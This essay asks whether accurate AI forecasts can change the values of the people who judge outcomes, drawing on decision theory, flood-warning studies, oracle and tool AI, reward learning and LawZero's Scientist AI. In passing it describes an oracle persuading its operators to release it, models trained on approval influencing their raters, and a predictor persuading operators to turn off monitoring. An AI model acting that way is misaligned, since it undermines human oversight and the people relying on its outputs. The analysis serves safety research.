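# When an AI's forecasts change the values of the people who judge them

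## What the division between forecasting and valuing assumes

Many proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) divide a decision into two parts. The AI predicts what each action would bring about, and people say which of the predicted results is better. This lets people use the AI's knowledge of cause and effect without having to write human values into it. Designs of this kind range from systems that only answer questions to systems that learn from people's ratings of predicted outcomes. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) make a similar division in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction technology and call the separate process of determining payoffs "judgment".

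Having an AI make forecasts while people judge the outcomes works as intended only if the forecasts inform people's choices without changing what they value.

### A levee or thirty relocated homes

A town on a river can build a levee, which leaves a 10% chance that 100 homes flood, or relocate 30 homes, after which no home is in danger. These figures are an AI's forecast, a statement of what would follow from an action, with or without probabilities. The town council counts each flooded home as a loss of 1 and each relocated home as a loss of 0.5. Those numbers are the council's valuation, its judgment of how bad each outcome is relative to the other. The council is the valuer, the person or group whose valuations decide between the forecast outcomes.

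The levee then costs 0.1 × 100 × 1 = 10 in expectation, and relocation costs 30 × 0.5 = 15. The council builds the levee. The general rule behind the arithmetic is

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × u(o)

where a is an action, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the town takes a, and u(o) is the value the council puts on o (negative for a loss). The sum runs over all the outcomes the action could have. In the best-known version of this theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, the statistician Leonard Savage kept two kinds of thing apart: states of the world, about which a person has beliefs, and outcomes, which a person wants or does not want. The split gives the two halves of Savage's scheme to different parties. P comes from the machine and u from the people.

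Now suppose the AI adds a description of the flood, with brown water up to the kitchen counters and mold in the walls a year later. The description is accurate, and the chance of a flood is still 10%. But council members who have read it count a flooded home as a loss of 2 instead of 1. The levee plan now has a loss of 20, while relocation still has a loss of 15, so the town moves 30 households. Any weight above 1.5, where the two plans tie, would have led to the same choice.

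The split therefore rests on this assumption:

u(o | m) = u(o | m′)

for every outcome o and every pair of accurate messages m and m′ that convey the same forecast. Here u(o | m) is the value that the valuer puts on o after receiving m. Decision theorists have long taken something close to this for granted. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, gave it the name invariance in 1986: however someone describes a choice, a person should prefer the same option. They thought the principle so basic that theorists build it into the way they describe options and rarely state it as an axiom that one could test. They also reported that it often fails, as when people chose differently between the same two cancer treatments depending on whether the figures counted survivors or deaths.

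Only the relative weights in the equation matter. If the description made council members feel worse about every kind of disruption, and they doubled the weight of a relocated home as well, the loss would be 20 with the levee and 30 with relocation, so they would still build the levee. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. In the first case the ratio changed, because a flooded home went from weighing as much as two relocated homes to weighing as much as four.

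Savage's theory also requires outcomes to be specific in every respect that matters to the person. In the encyclopedia's example of a weekend drink, lemonade is worth more on a hot day than on a cold one, so "lemonade in hot weather" must be a separate outcome. "A flooded home" is also too vague. If a council member had pictured wet carpets and then learns about the mold, the new weight they give the outcome reflects a corrected belief about what a flood involves. This approach has a limit, because an analyst who listed "a flooded home, vividly described" as a separate outcome would make the assumption true by definition. The AI would then be choosing what people evaluate whenever it chose its words.

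Finally, the equation compares one message with another and leaves out the case of no message. Any forecast of a flood, however dryly worded, may lead people to dwell on floods and raise the weight by the same amount. The equation would then hold and the AI could not steer the council through its wording, but the council's values would still differ from those it held before it asked.

### Four ways a forecast changes a choice

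A forecast can correct a belief. Suppose the council believed a levee had a 20% chance of failing. The levee would then cost 20, and the council would relocate the homes. The AI's forecast of 10% lowers the cost to 10, so the council builds the levee instead. The split exists to allow such corrections, and nobody objects to them.

A forecast can also instill a false belief, even when it is accurate. Council members may read the description of the flood, find it easy to picture, and leave the meeting thinking that a flood is more likely than the stated 10%.

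The other two ways leave beliefs unchanged. The description may raise the weight council members give a flooded home only while the images are fresh, so that the weight is back to 1 by next month's meeting. Or it may change their values lastingly, so that a year later they still count the loss of a home to water as twice as bad as they used to, and vote accordingly on drainage and insurance. A preference shift is a change in what a person values, as distinct from a change in what that person believes will happen. Passing and lasting shifts can produce the same vote on the night.

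Standard theory has little room for either. Dietrich and List (2011) describe the usual position in economics and political science: a person's fundamental preferences are fixed, and any change in preference between options comes from new information. Their own model allows preferences to change without new information. Each option has many dimensions, and only some of them motivate the person at a given time. In the town, relocation might differ from the levee in safety, in money and in whether old neighbors stay together. A description of rising water can make safety the dimension that motivates people, even though they have learned nothing new about safety, money or neighbors.

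Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write the same distinction into a model of a person who deals with an AI over time. They keep separate accounts of the world (x), the person's beliefs about it (b) and the person's preferences (θ), along with the AI's action (a) and the way it presents information or frames options (m). At each step the new values of the first three depend on all five:

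(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

In Kanwal and Tran's notation, forming a correct or false belief changes b, and a passing or lasting change of weight is a change in θ. They divide θ further into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and sense of identity to abstract values. The division between forecasting and valuing assumes that θ stays the same when one accurate m replaces another, while b can move toward the truth.

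### What one would have to measure

No one can tell from the council's vote which of these changes happened. The council rejects the levee whenever the chance of a flood, times 100 homes, times the weight of a flooded home, exceeds the cost of relocation, so doubling the chance has the same effect as doubling the weight.

| Case | Chance of flood | Loss per flooded home | Loss per relocated home | Cost of levee | Cost of relocation |
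|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the description | 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 |
| Belief doubles | 20% | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 15 |
| Weight of a flood doubles | 10% | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 15 |
| Both weights double | 10% | 2 | 1 | 20 | 30 |

The difficulty is general. Savage could infer a single set of beliefs from choices only by assuming, among other things, that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rival theory requires weaker assumptions, but under it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that disagree even about which events are more likely.

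An experimenter has to measure beliefs and valuations separately. To measure beliefs, the experimenter asks people how likely and how damaging a flood would be, before and after the message, and compares their answers with the best available estimate. Movement toward the estimate is correction, and movement away from it is error. To measure valuations without relying on the AI's forecast, the experimenter can use lotteries with stated odds, a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. A council might be asked what chance of losing one home to a flood would be as bad as relocating one home for certain. If it gives the flood loss a weight of 1 and the relocation a weight of 0.5, it answers 50%. If the weight of the flood loss has doubled, it answers 25%, whatever it believes about the river. Asking again weeks later, after the description has faded, separates a passing shift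 from a lasting one. Comparison with a group that receives no forecast shows whether even the plain version has changed people's answers. The question itself may also affect the answers, since, as Kanwal and Tran note, people express different preferences when asked to choose, rate or price the same options.

Two experiments on real flood warnings, neither involving an AI, show how much of this a good study can cover and how much it tends to leave open. For *Virtual Flood Experience Enhances Preparedness Through Emotional and Neural Engagement* (2026), Fujimi, Kochiyama and colleagues surveyed 1,000 residents of Osaka online. Some saw official flood maps, and others saw silent 16-second videos that showed, from street level, the flooding that official maps predict. Two further groups saw ordinary maps and videos with no flood. On a six-point scale, intentions to prepare rose by 0.45 after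 the flood videos and by 0.27 after the flood maps, a small but statistically significant difference. Fear differed far more, at 3.09 for the videos and 2.22 for the maps on a four-point scale. Yet the two formats had similar effects on how much people raised their estimates of the likelihood of a flood and of the damage it would do.

One would expect roughly that pattern if the videos changed people's weights and left their beliefs where the maps would have put them, but it doesn't prove that this happened. Fujimi and colleagues measured each belief with a single question and never asked how bad a flooded home would be compared with anything else. They used a statistical analysis to attribute the extra willingness to prepare to fear, but they assigned people at random to videos and maps, not to levels of fear. And because they measured everything straight after the viewing, they couldn't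 distinguish a shift that lasted an hour from one that lasted for years.

Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2022), in *After the virtual flood*, came closer to holding beliefs fixed. They put 108 people in the Netherlands through a virtual reality flood, first in a home protected by sandbags and then in the neighbors' unprotected one. The participants then played a game as homeowners facing a stated flood risk of 1% a year for 25 years, and decided how much to spend on protection. They spent an average of 7,600 units of the game's currency, compared with 6,400 in a group of 276 who had not seen the virtual flood. Only 14% spent nothing, compared with 25% of the other group. Both groups were given the same odds, so different estimates of the odds should not explain the gap. However, the comparison is weakened because the second group was a separate online sample and the researchers did not assign people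 to the groups at random.

Participants' beliefs also changed after the virtual flood. They gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood at their own homes, though nothing in the experience bore on that chance, and they expected slightly deeper water than before. Their average estimate of the depth was well over two meters, while government maps showed about one meter at their addresses, so the experience moved them further from the official figure. Any extra precaution they took at home could have come from a mistaken belief, from giving more weight to flooding, or from both. Four weeks later, 78 of them played the game again and spent 6,700 on average. That figure was statistically indistinguishable from both their earlier spending and the comparison group's, so the change could have been temporary or lasting.

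### Three questions for the evidence

The assumption behind the division raises three separate questions. The most basic is whether people who end up with the same beliefs weigh outcomes differently depending on which accurate forecast they received.

If the council's weights do move, whether the AI is rewarded for moving them depends on how it was trained. Suppose the town trains its AI on how satisfied the council is with the plan it chooses. A council that has come to dread floods may be especially pleased with a plan that rules them out, so training will favor frightening descriptions. An AI trained only on whether its 10% was accurate is not rewarded for describing the kitchen counters and the mold. It may still describe them, out of habits picked up from its training text, and the council's weights will move just as far. Changing what the training rewards would therefore help only with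 the first AI.

Whether the shift in values is objectionable remains an open question. Kanwal and Tran hold that "preference influence is neither bad nor avoidable" and ask which kinds a person could accept. Fujimi and colleagues see their videos as a potentially responsible way to reach people who prepare too little, and distinguish them from messages meant to frighten. The levee arithmetic can't settle the question, because relocating the homes comes out 5 worse than building the levee under the council's old weights and 5 better under its new ones.

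## Designs in which the AI forecasts and people judge

Researchers have proposed separating forecasts from valuations for different purposes: to explain how inexpensive prediction changes human work, to keep a powerful AI from acting on its own, to improve government, and to teach a machine a task without letting it crash while it learns. Each proposal specifies what the machine outputs and what people supply, but most give much less attention to how the output affects the people who receive it.

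### Judgment as costly work

Standard decision theory assumes that people know their payoffs, but in the model by Agrawal and colleagues, they have to spend time working them out. In one example, a scan shows a mass in a patient's liver, and the AI estimates the chances that the mass is benign, malignant or not real. An invasive examination is the safe action, because it settles the question and removes any cancer. Leaving the mass alone is risky. People supply the payoffs, such as how bad it is to operate on a harmless mass or to leave a malignant one in place.

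The formal version has two possible states of the world. The safe action has a payoff of S in both. In each state, the risky action has a payoff of either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. The decision maker doesn't know which, but thinks the chance of R is v in either state. By assumption, the risky action's expected payoff, vR + (1 − v)r, is no more than S, so someone with neither a prediction nor a judgment takes the safe action.

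Suppose that S is 60, R is 100, r is 0, v is 0.5, and the two states are equally likely. An AI that identifies the state perfectly adds nothing by itself, because someone who knows the state but not the payoffs expects 50 from the risky action and still takes the safe 60. If judgment takes no time or effort, the decision maker learns which action is better in each state, even without a prediction. There is a 25% chance that the risky action is better in both states, in which case they take it and get 100. Otherwise they take the 60, so the average is 70. If they also have the prediction, they take the risky action whenever it is better in the state that will occur. The chance of that is 50%, so the average rises to 80.

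Agrawal and colleagues then add the cost of delay. A quantity λ̂, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly judgment works, and the decision maker's payoff shrinks by this factor for each state they think through. With the same numbers as before:

| Quality of judgment (λ̂) | Payoff with prediction | Payoff without prediction | Value of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 60 | 4 |
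| 0.9 | 72 | 60.75 | 11.25 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 70 | 10 |

Prediction and judgment are complements when improving one raises the value of the other. Agrawal and colleagues write in their summary that the two are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". At 0.7 it is too difficult. People would lose more by thinking than they could gain, so they take the safe action whatever the AI predicts. Between 0.75 and about 0.94, better judgment makes prediction more valuable. The formal result also has an upper limit, above which prediction and judgment are substitutes. Above 0.94, people without a prediction find it worthwhile to think through both states. A further improvement in judgment therefore helps them more than it helps people with a prediction, who need to think about only one state.

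In this model, people use a forecast to decide which state is worth thinking about. When they judge that state, they discover a fact that doesn't depend on the AI's wording. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the form of the prediction, which they call an important design variable. But they focus there on the accuracy of predictions and the quality of decisions, and don't consider whether the form could change the payoffs themselves.

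### Oracles, tools and betting markets

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyzes "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. People choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. The paper considers the risk that an oracle with goals of its own might use its answers to talk its operators into releasing it or acting on its behalf. It examines precautions such as isolating the machine, restricting what it can output and resetting it between questions. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

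These precautions were meant for a machine that manipulates people on purpose, but some of them would also limit accidental influence. For example, an oracle limited to numerical answers can give the town council the 10% chance of a flood that remains with the levee, but it can't describe brown water in the kitchens.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools. An agent calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the results: the best action, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that score well. His example was Google Maps, which suggests routes that a driver can ignore. Karnofsky argued that a tool would have no overarching wants, so people would have no reason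 to expect it to deliberately mislead them in how it displayed its results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticizing, replied that choosing which consequences to show is a hard problem.

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson describes futarchy, a form of government in which a market does the forecasting. Elected representatives define a formula for national welfare, which officials later measure. Speculators bet on how high welfare will be if the government adopts a policy and how high it will be if the government doesn't. The market cancels the bets about the option the government doesn't choose. If prices clearly show that the policy would raise welfare, it becomes law.

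The river town could use this system. Its voters might adopt a score that starts at 100 and loses 1 point for each flooded home and 0.5 for each relocated one. If traders put the chance of a flood at 10%, they would price the levee at 90 and relocation at 85, and the town would build the levee.

Under futarchy, voters set the weights before they see the market prices, so a forecast about the levee cannot change the weights used to decide whether to build it. Someone using an oracle or a tool usually sees the forecast before judging. But futarchy's protection lasts only until the next vote on the formula, when voters who have spent a year watching the market price of a flood may choose different weights.

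### Ratings of imagined behavior

Agrawal and colleagues point out that when people already know the best action for a common situation, they can program it into a machine. Reward learning is a similar approach in which people judge a sample of outcomes and the machine learns to predict their judgments in cases they haven't seen.

The outcomes people judge can be imagined. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST. The system first uses recorded data to learn a model of how its surroundings respond to actions. It then uses the model to generate imagined sequences of behavior, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. An agent then plans with the model and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

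The method generates four kinds of sequence for people to label: those on which the networks disagree most, those they predict to be best, those they predict to be worst, and those least like any seen before. Showing people the sequences predicted to be best can reveal mistakes before an agent acts on them. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. The first sequences that the networks rated highly went past the goal into an empty corner, because the networks had wrongly extrapolated from a few demonstrations. The error went away once the user labeled the corner neutral.

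In this navigation test, ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Rival methods, which could collect people's judgments only on situations that arose in the training environment, produced agents that failed 75% of the time. The second test was recognizing handwritten digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, although the model that generated images had been trained on all ten. ReQueST again did much better than its rivals. In both tests, it lost this advantage when the agent started in the same conditions as in training, doing about as well as the other methods or worse. In the third test, a car racing game, ReQueST did better than the other methods even though the conditions did not change.

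In all three tests, a computer program that already had the correct answers took the place of the user. It gave a state the same label no matter how many imagined crashes it had been shown. The tests therefore show how well the method learns fixed values, but they can't show whether imagined outcomes change the values of the person who rates them.

The simulated user also supplied only part of the valuation. It sorted steps into categories, and the researchers decided how much each category counted. They gave a good step 1 and an unsafe step −10 in the navigation test, but 10 and −1 in the racing game. The levee decision depends on this kind of ratio. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may be unable to judge behavior in long, complex tasks, such as running a public transit system or choosing a sequence of drug treatments.

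Later researchers used feedback from real people. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports that ReQueST could train an agent in a three-dimensional environment with about a tenth as much unsafe behavior as reinforcement learning typically requires. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) changed the procedure further with DROPJ, the method in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. A person spends a few minutes driving a car in a learned simulator, where crashes do no damage. The person then compares pairs of clips from these drives and says which one they prefer and why. A preference based on safety counts for more. With the paper's example weights, it enters the training data as 1, while an ordinary preference enters as 0.75.

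In their experiments, comparing clips led to better driving than other kinds of feedback. Giving safety reasons could make the agent safer, sometimes at a cost to its performance or to other aspects of safety. Real people's values, unlike those of the simulated users, may also change during the simulation. Someone who has just spent several minutes crashing a simulated car may give crashes more weight than before, much as people who went through a virtual flood in Mol, Botzen and Blasch's study spent more on flood protection in a game. The reward model would then learn the weights people have after the simulation.

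### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most detailed current design comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helps lead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. The proposed measures to keep the system from subtly influencing the world included training it on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world and asking it only counterfactual questions. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that these questions are about how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. They say that ensuring accurate replies remains an open problem.

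*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's training methods produce unintended goals in two ways. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, and a model trained on human approval earns reward for the effects its answers have on the people who evaluate them. The paper proposes a design meant to avoid both.

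Bengio and colleagues begin with what they call contextualization, which means rewriting the training data so that claims become reports of claims. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a record that Ptolemy wrote this, which is true even though the claim is false. Measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements can enter as facts, while most other text enters as something that a certain source said at a certain time. Moral claims and other value judgments are treated the same way, so "Red is the best color" becomes a record that someone said so. A system trained on these data could estimate how strongly residents would object to losing their homes, but it would have no special authority on how bad the loss is.

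The predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a set of starting probabilities on all the data:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, P₀ gives the starting probabilities and Dₙ is the dataset. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the evidence, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

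The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. Developers can't even choose between saved versions of the predictor by how well their forecasts turned out after release. They can add what happened after a forecast to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary evidence about the world.

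Bengio and colleagues also express the idea as a symmetry. If a reshuffling of possible futures leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, a consequence-invariant predictor must give matching answers before and after the reshuffling. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any probability between 25% and 75% that the predictor announces for a step up becomes the actual probability. A predictor trained to bring the number to +5 could announce 75% whenever the number was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

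A consequence-invariant predictor can't push the number toward +5 from both sides of 0, because swapping up and down leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. If it favors a step up at 3, it must favor a step down by the same amount at −3. It could still hold the number near 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

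A separate layer of software decides which answers to release. People first name a harmful event, H. Before the software releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of H compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the software withholds the answer.

### What the safety theorem proves

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers would together raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit. The result is

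P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialized predictors with similar scores on the training objective. C is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any group, and training could raise the share no more than a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The bound holds at every step of training.

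The proof is short if we assume that such a C exists. The theorem's practical value depends on C and R both being small, and the argument that they are is informal. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental health chatbot that harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each, while the predictor checks every message for safety. If the predictor had a 1% chance of wrongly passing any one message, and the errors were independent, the chance of it passing all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, since real errors may not be independent. For C, they argue that training contains no signal that favors the dangerous predictors, so it could favor them only by accident. In practice, nobody can compute C or R directly. Experiments could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but they couldn't certify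 that it is right.

The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. It leaves out mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but do not supply a finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

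### Readers of an honest forecast

Bengio and colleagues consider how people respond to forecasts when they discuss self-fulfilling forecasts and harm. For self-fulfilling forecasts, the release software looks for an answer that would still be accurate after people had heard it. Their examples of the harm H include persuading operators to turn off monitoring, and the mental health chatbot harms users by gradually making them more vulnerable. They do not discuss an honest and accurate forecast that changes what its readers value.

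The guardrail could account for such a change if people wrote it into H, but they would first have to decide which changes in values count as harm. The system would also have to handle small effects that add up. If a council asks for 100 forecasts a year, each might shift the weight people give to a flooded home too little for the software to withhold the forecast, while the total shift is large. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem for harm in general. They assume that the accumulated risk stays within the limit and leave how to allocate that risk across answers to future work.

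If nobody includes changed values in H, the theorem offers little protection against them. Its argument for safety is that a dangerous predictor would have to coordinate many false assurances, but the council in the levee example changes its weights after a single accurate description.

The form of the output helps somewhat, because the predictor's basic answer is a probability, which leaves little room for vivid language. But the system can also show the statements that the Explainer proposed. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer the generator, say that it need not be as neutral as the predictor, because the predictor checks its statements. The predictor checks whether a statement is likely to be true, so "Mold will grow in the walls" would pass regardless of how it affected the council's view of floods.

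Consequence-invariant training doesn't prevent such side effects either, but the design offers one way to look for them. The predictor has to answer questions about what would happen if it gave a certain answer, so the council could ask how reading the description would change the council's own weights. How much the council could trust the reply would depend on how much the training data revealed about people's values before and after they read such descriptions.

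### The case for leaving ends to people

The designers' best argument is that people keep the authority to choose goals. Fornasiere and colleagues describe human values as hard to specify, open to revision and far from universally shared. If developers wrote one version of those values into a machine that acts by itself, they would need to get it right and then find a way to change it later. A town that uses a forecaster can vote differently next year. Bengio and colleagues also hold that people should decide what counts as harm, and they admit that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably be enough to solve the alignment problem. They think their own definition can be imperfect because it affects only what the guardrail blocks.

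These designs also have an advantage over approval-based training because nothing in an honest forecaster's training favors changes in people's values that serve the AI. A sustained campaign of influence is therefore less likely, although a single change could still do harm.

The other main argument for this split is that it gives the AI the part of the decision in which people can find its mistakes, because they can check forecasts against what happened. A regional authority can collect all the cases in which the AI gave a 10% chance of a flood and see whether about one in ten flooded. A court can do the same with the risk scores that judges see before they rule on bail. Such records could not show that a relocated home counts half as much as a flooded one.

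This check has practical limits. A town sees results only for the plan it chose, and it may wait decades to learn whether a forecast about a levee was accurate. More importantly, a record of accuracy can't show whether the values of the people who read the forecasts have changed.

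## The argument that every forecast needs a description

Even a forecaster that never makes a mistake has to decide what to tell people. The same plan allows many accurate forecasts, and a good record of accuracy doesn't favor one of them over another. An argument against the split starts from this point:

1. An action has more consequences than anyone can read about.
2. Someone or something must therefore select some of them and put them into words.
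3. Two accurate selections can lead the same person to value the same outcome differently.
4. Requiring a forecast to be accurate therefore doesn't settle how people will value the outcome. Part of the valuation depends on how the description was chosen.

Yudkowsky used the first two steps to argue against Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. Philosophers had already debated the third step when they asked what a person would want if they knew everything.

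### Choosing which consequences to report

Karnofsky suggested that a tool could print its plan in readable form and answer questions about the plan's effect on any particular thing, using fixed procedures that pursue no goal. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) and the discussion that followed it, Yudkowsky objected that a question about effects is a question about "the effects I care about". Suppose that two plans would both get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. If the AI has no information that music matters, it may leave out this difference. It may also offer to free up computer storage without mentioning that this would overwrite everyone's music. If people tell it to report every change to a file, it may have to list changes to its own internal files too. A complete report would cover everything people value, but it would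 be too long for anyone to finish.

The number of possible reports grows quickly with the number of facts. If the AI knows 30 facts about life in the river town after a flood, and the council has time for 5, the AI can choose them in 142,506 ways, and each selection can be worded and ordered differently.

Karnofsky again used Google Maps as his example. The program doesn't think as a driver does, yet its route map helps drivers understand what will happen if they follow its directions. He wrote that software developers have built such displays successfully many times. Yudkowsky replied that programs for harder problems are less readable. The winning entry in Netflix's competition to predict movie ratings blended 107 algorithms, and it would be much harder to work out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good tools for finding out.

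The Google Maps example shows that people can select useful information for a familiar task. The developers knew that drivers mostly want to know how long a route takes and where it goes. For a levee or a new drug, the designers may not know what people will care about. Letting the council ask questions helps because the council can then do some of the selecting, but it won't ask about mold in flooded walls if it has never heard of the problem. If the council asks what else it would want to know, the AI needs a model of what the council cares about, as Yudkowsky said.

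The second step therefore holds, although people and the AI can share the work of selecting, but it doesn't establish the third. A family that never hears about the threat to the music collection is mistaken about what the plan would do, but it still values music as much as before. One more sentence would correct the mistake. Yudkowsky's examples show that an AI needs to know a lot about human values to make a useful forecast. To show that accurate forecasts can also change those values, one has to find differences that remain after people have all the missing facts.

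### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers have studied the extreme case, in which no relevant information is missing. On the simplest desire-based theory of welfare, whatever a person wants is good for them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the counterexample of someone who wants to take a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Full-information accounts avoid this problem by defining a person's good as what they would want if they knew the relevant facts.

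An account of this kind could answer the third step. On that account, each council member has one weight they would give a flooded home if they knew everything. A description that moved them toward that weight would correct a mistake, much as a forecast of 10% corrects a mistaken belief that the chance is 20%.

In Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, Brandt's term for repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind "in an ideally vivid way" and at an appropriate time. Brandt wanted any change in desire to come from facts and logic alone, so he excluded evaluative language, rewards and the prestige of an adviser. A council member who dreads floods because of one bad night in childhood might dread them less after going over the river's history often enough. The split rests on a similar hope,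 that people can be given facts without also being given values.

Peter Railton changed the account in 1986 by asking what the informed person would advise, because the informed person's own desires may not suit the actual person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who knows everything and so has no desire to look up movie times, though looking them up may be a good idea for an ordinary person who wants to see a movie. In one of Shemmer's examples, a laborer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems, but a hard mathematical problem might do nothing for the actual laborer. Railton therefore defined a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they considered their actual situation while "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning.

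### Several vivid pictures of the same facts

Brandt and Railton both require the information to be vivid. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objected to Brandt's requirement because people can represent the same facts in different ways and be motivated differently as a result. A council member could learn about a flood from a table of water depths, a map, a film shot in a kitchen or a neighbor's story. Each might be accurate, and vivid in its own way, yet lead the member to give the flood a different weight. Brandt needs a standard for choosing the ideal representation, and the facts about the river don't provide one.

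Using all four would be fairer than choosing one, and the council could do that, but no list of ways to represent a flood is complete. Someone would also have to decide how many films of flooded kitchens to show for each film of a family packing up its home.

David Enoch (2005) gives a reason why such a standard is hard to find, in a passage that appears in *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's online summary of the debate. People check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and nobody would have this reason to check. On a typical full-information account, the informed person's reaction makes something good for them, so there is no separate fact about their good that a better description could help them detect, and no record of past floods could show that a film was too vivid.

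Someone who believes in independent facts about what is good for people can avoid Enoch's objection by saying that a good description helps people see those facts. But the AI would then have to know the facts, or at least which descriptions lead people toward them, and the split was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### The order of experience and the person who results

David Sobel and Connie Rosati asked what it would take to be fully informed about a way of life. According to crazy88's article, Sobel (1994) claimed that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, a person who has lost two homes to floods doesn't experience a house by the river as a newcomer does. The order in which someone experiences different lives may therefore affect how they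 judge them.

Sobel considered removing the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But someone with an adventurer's outlook who recovers the memory of a quiet life may be unable to judge what that life was like for the person who lived it. Sobel added that the process might drive the person insane. It might also introduce a new bias, because someone who had known far better lives might decide that their ordinary self would be better off dead.

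Rosati (1995) emphasized how much the informed person would have changed. Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper gives the example of someone who freely points out their friends' faults. An ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts. The actual person may have none, so the adviser's wishes may not move them. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants it.

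Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. It's easy to compare licorice and peach ice cream, because you can try both without changing your tastes. It's much harder to compare a life of sympathy for others with a life of deliberate insensitivity, because fully appreciating each one takes a different sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely that they might have no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

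These objections apply to an extreme standard, far above what a council learns from two pages about a flood. Norlin points out that Rosati never proves that the adviser is impossible, and that the arguments don't apply if full information means only what a person is capable of knowing. Gwern's summary makes a similar reply to Sobel, whose argument assumes that the procedure must never err. Gwern argues that no moral theory could meet this demand. Informed preference may therefore be a good but imperfect guide. But this defense gives the split only limited support, because a modest standard allows more than one answer. Two councils that read different accurate reports, or the same reports in a different order, may both count as well informed and still disagree about how much weight to give a flooded home.

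In their article, crazy88 and a co-author suggest combining such answers. A computer would simulate several versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another. Nobody would need amnesia, and the versions could reach a decision even if their verdicts conflicted. In the river town, the voters could be simulated council members who had each read a different description of the flood. Someone would still have to choose which descriptions to include. crazy88 and the co-author acknowledge a version of this problem, since choosing members at random might produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible paths led to insanity.

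Shemmer raises another difficulty. The fully informed self needs some standard for turning its own desires into advice for the actual person. Telling it to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means promoting the person's well-being, which is what the theory is supposed to define. An AI told to describe outcomes in the most helpful way would face the same circularity, because it would need a view of what was good for the council before it could choose words to help the council decide.

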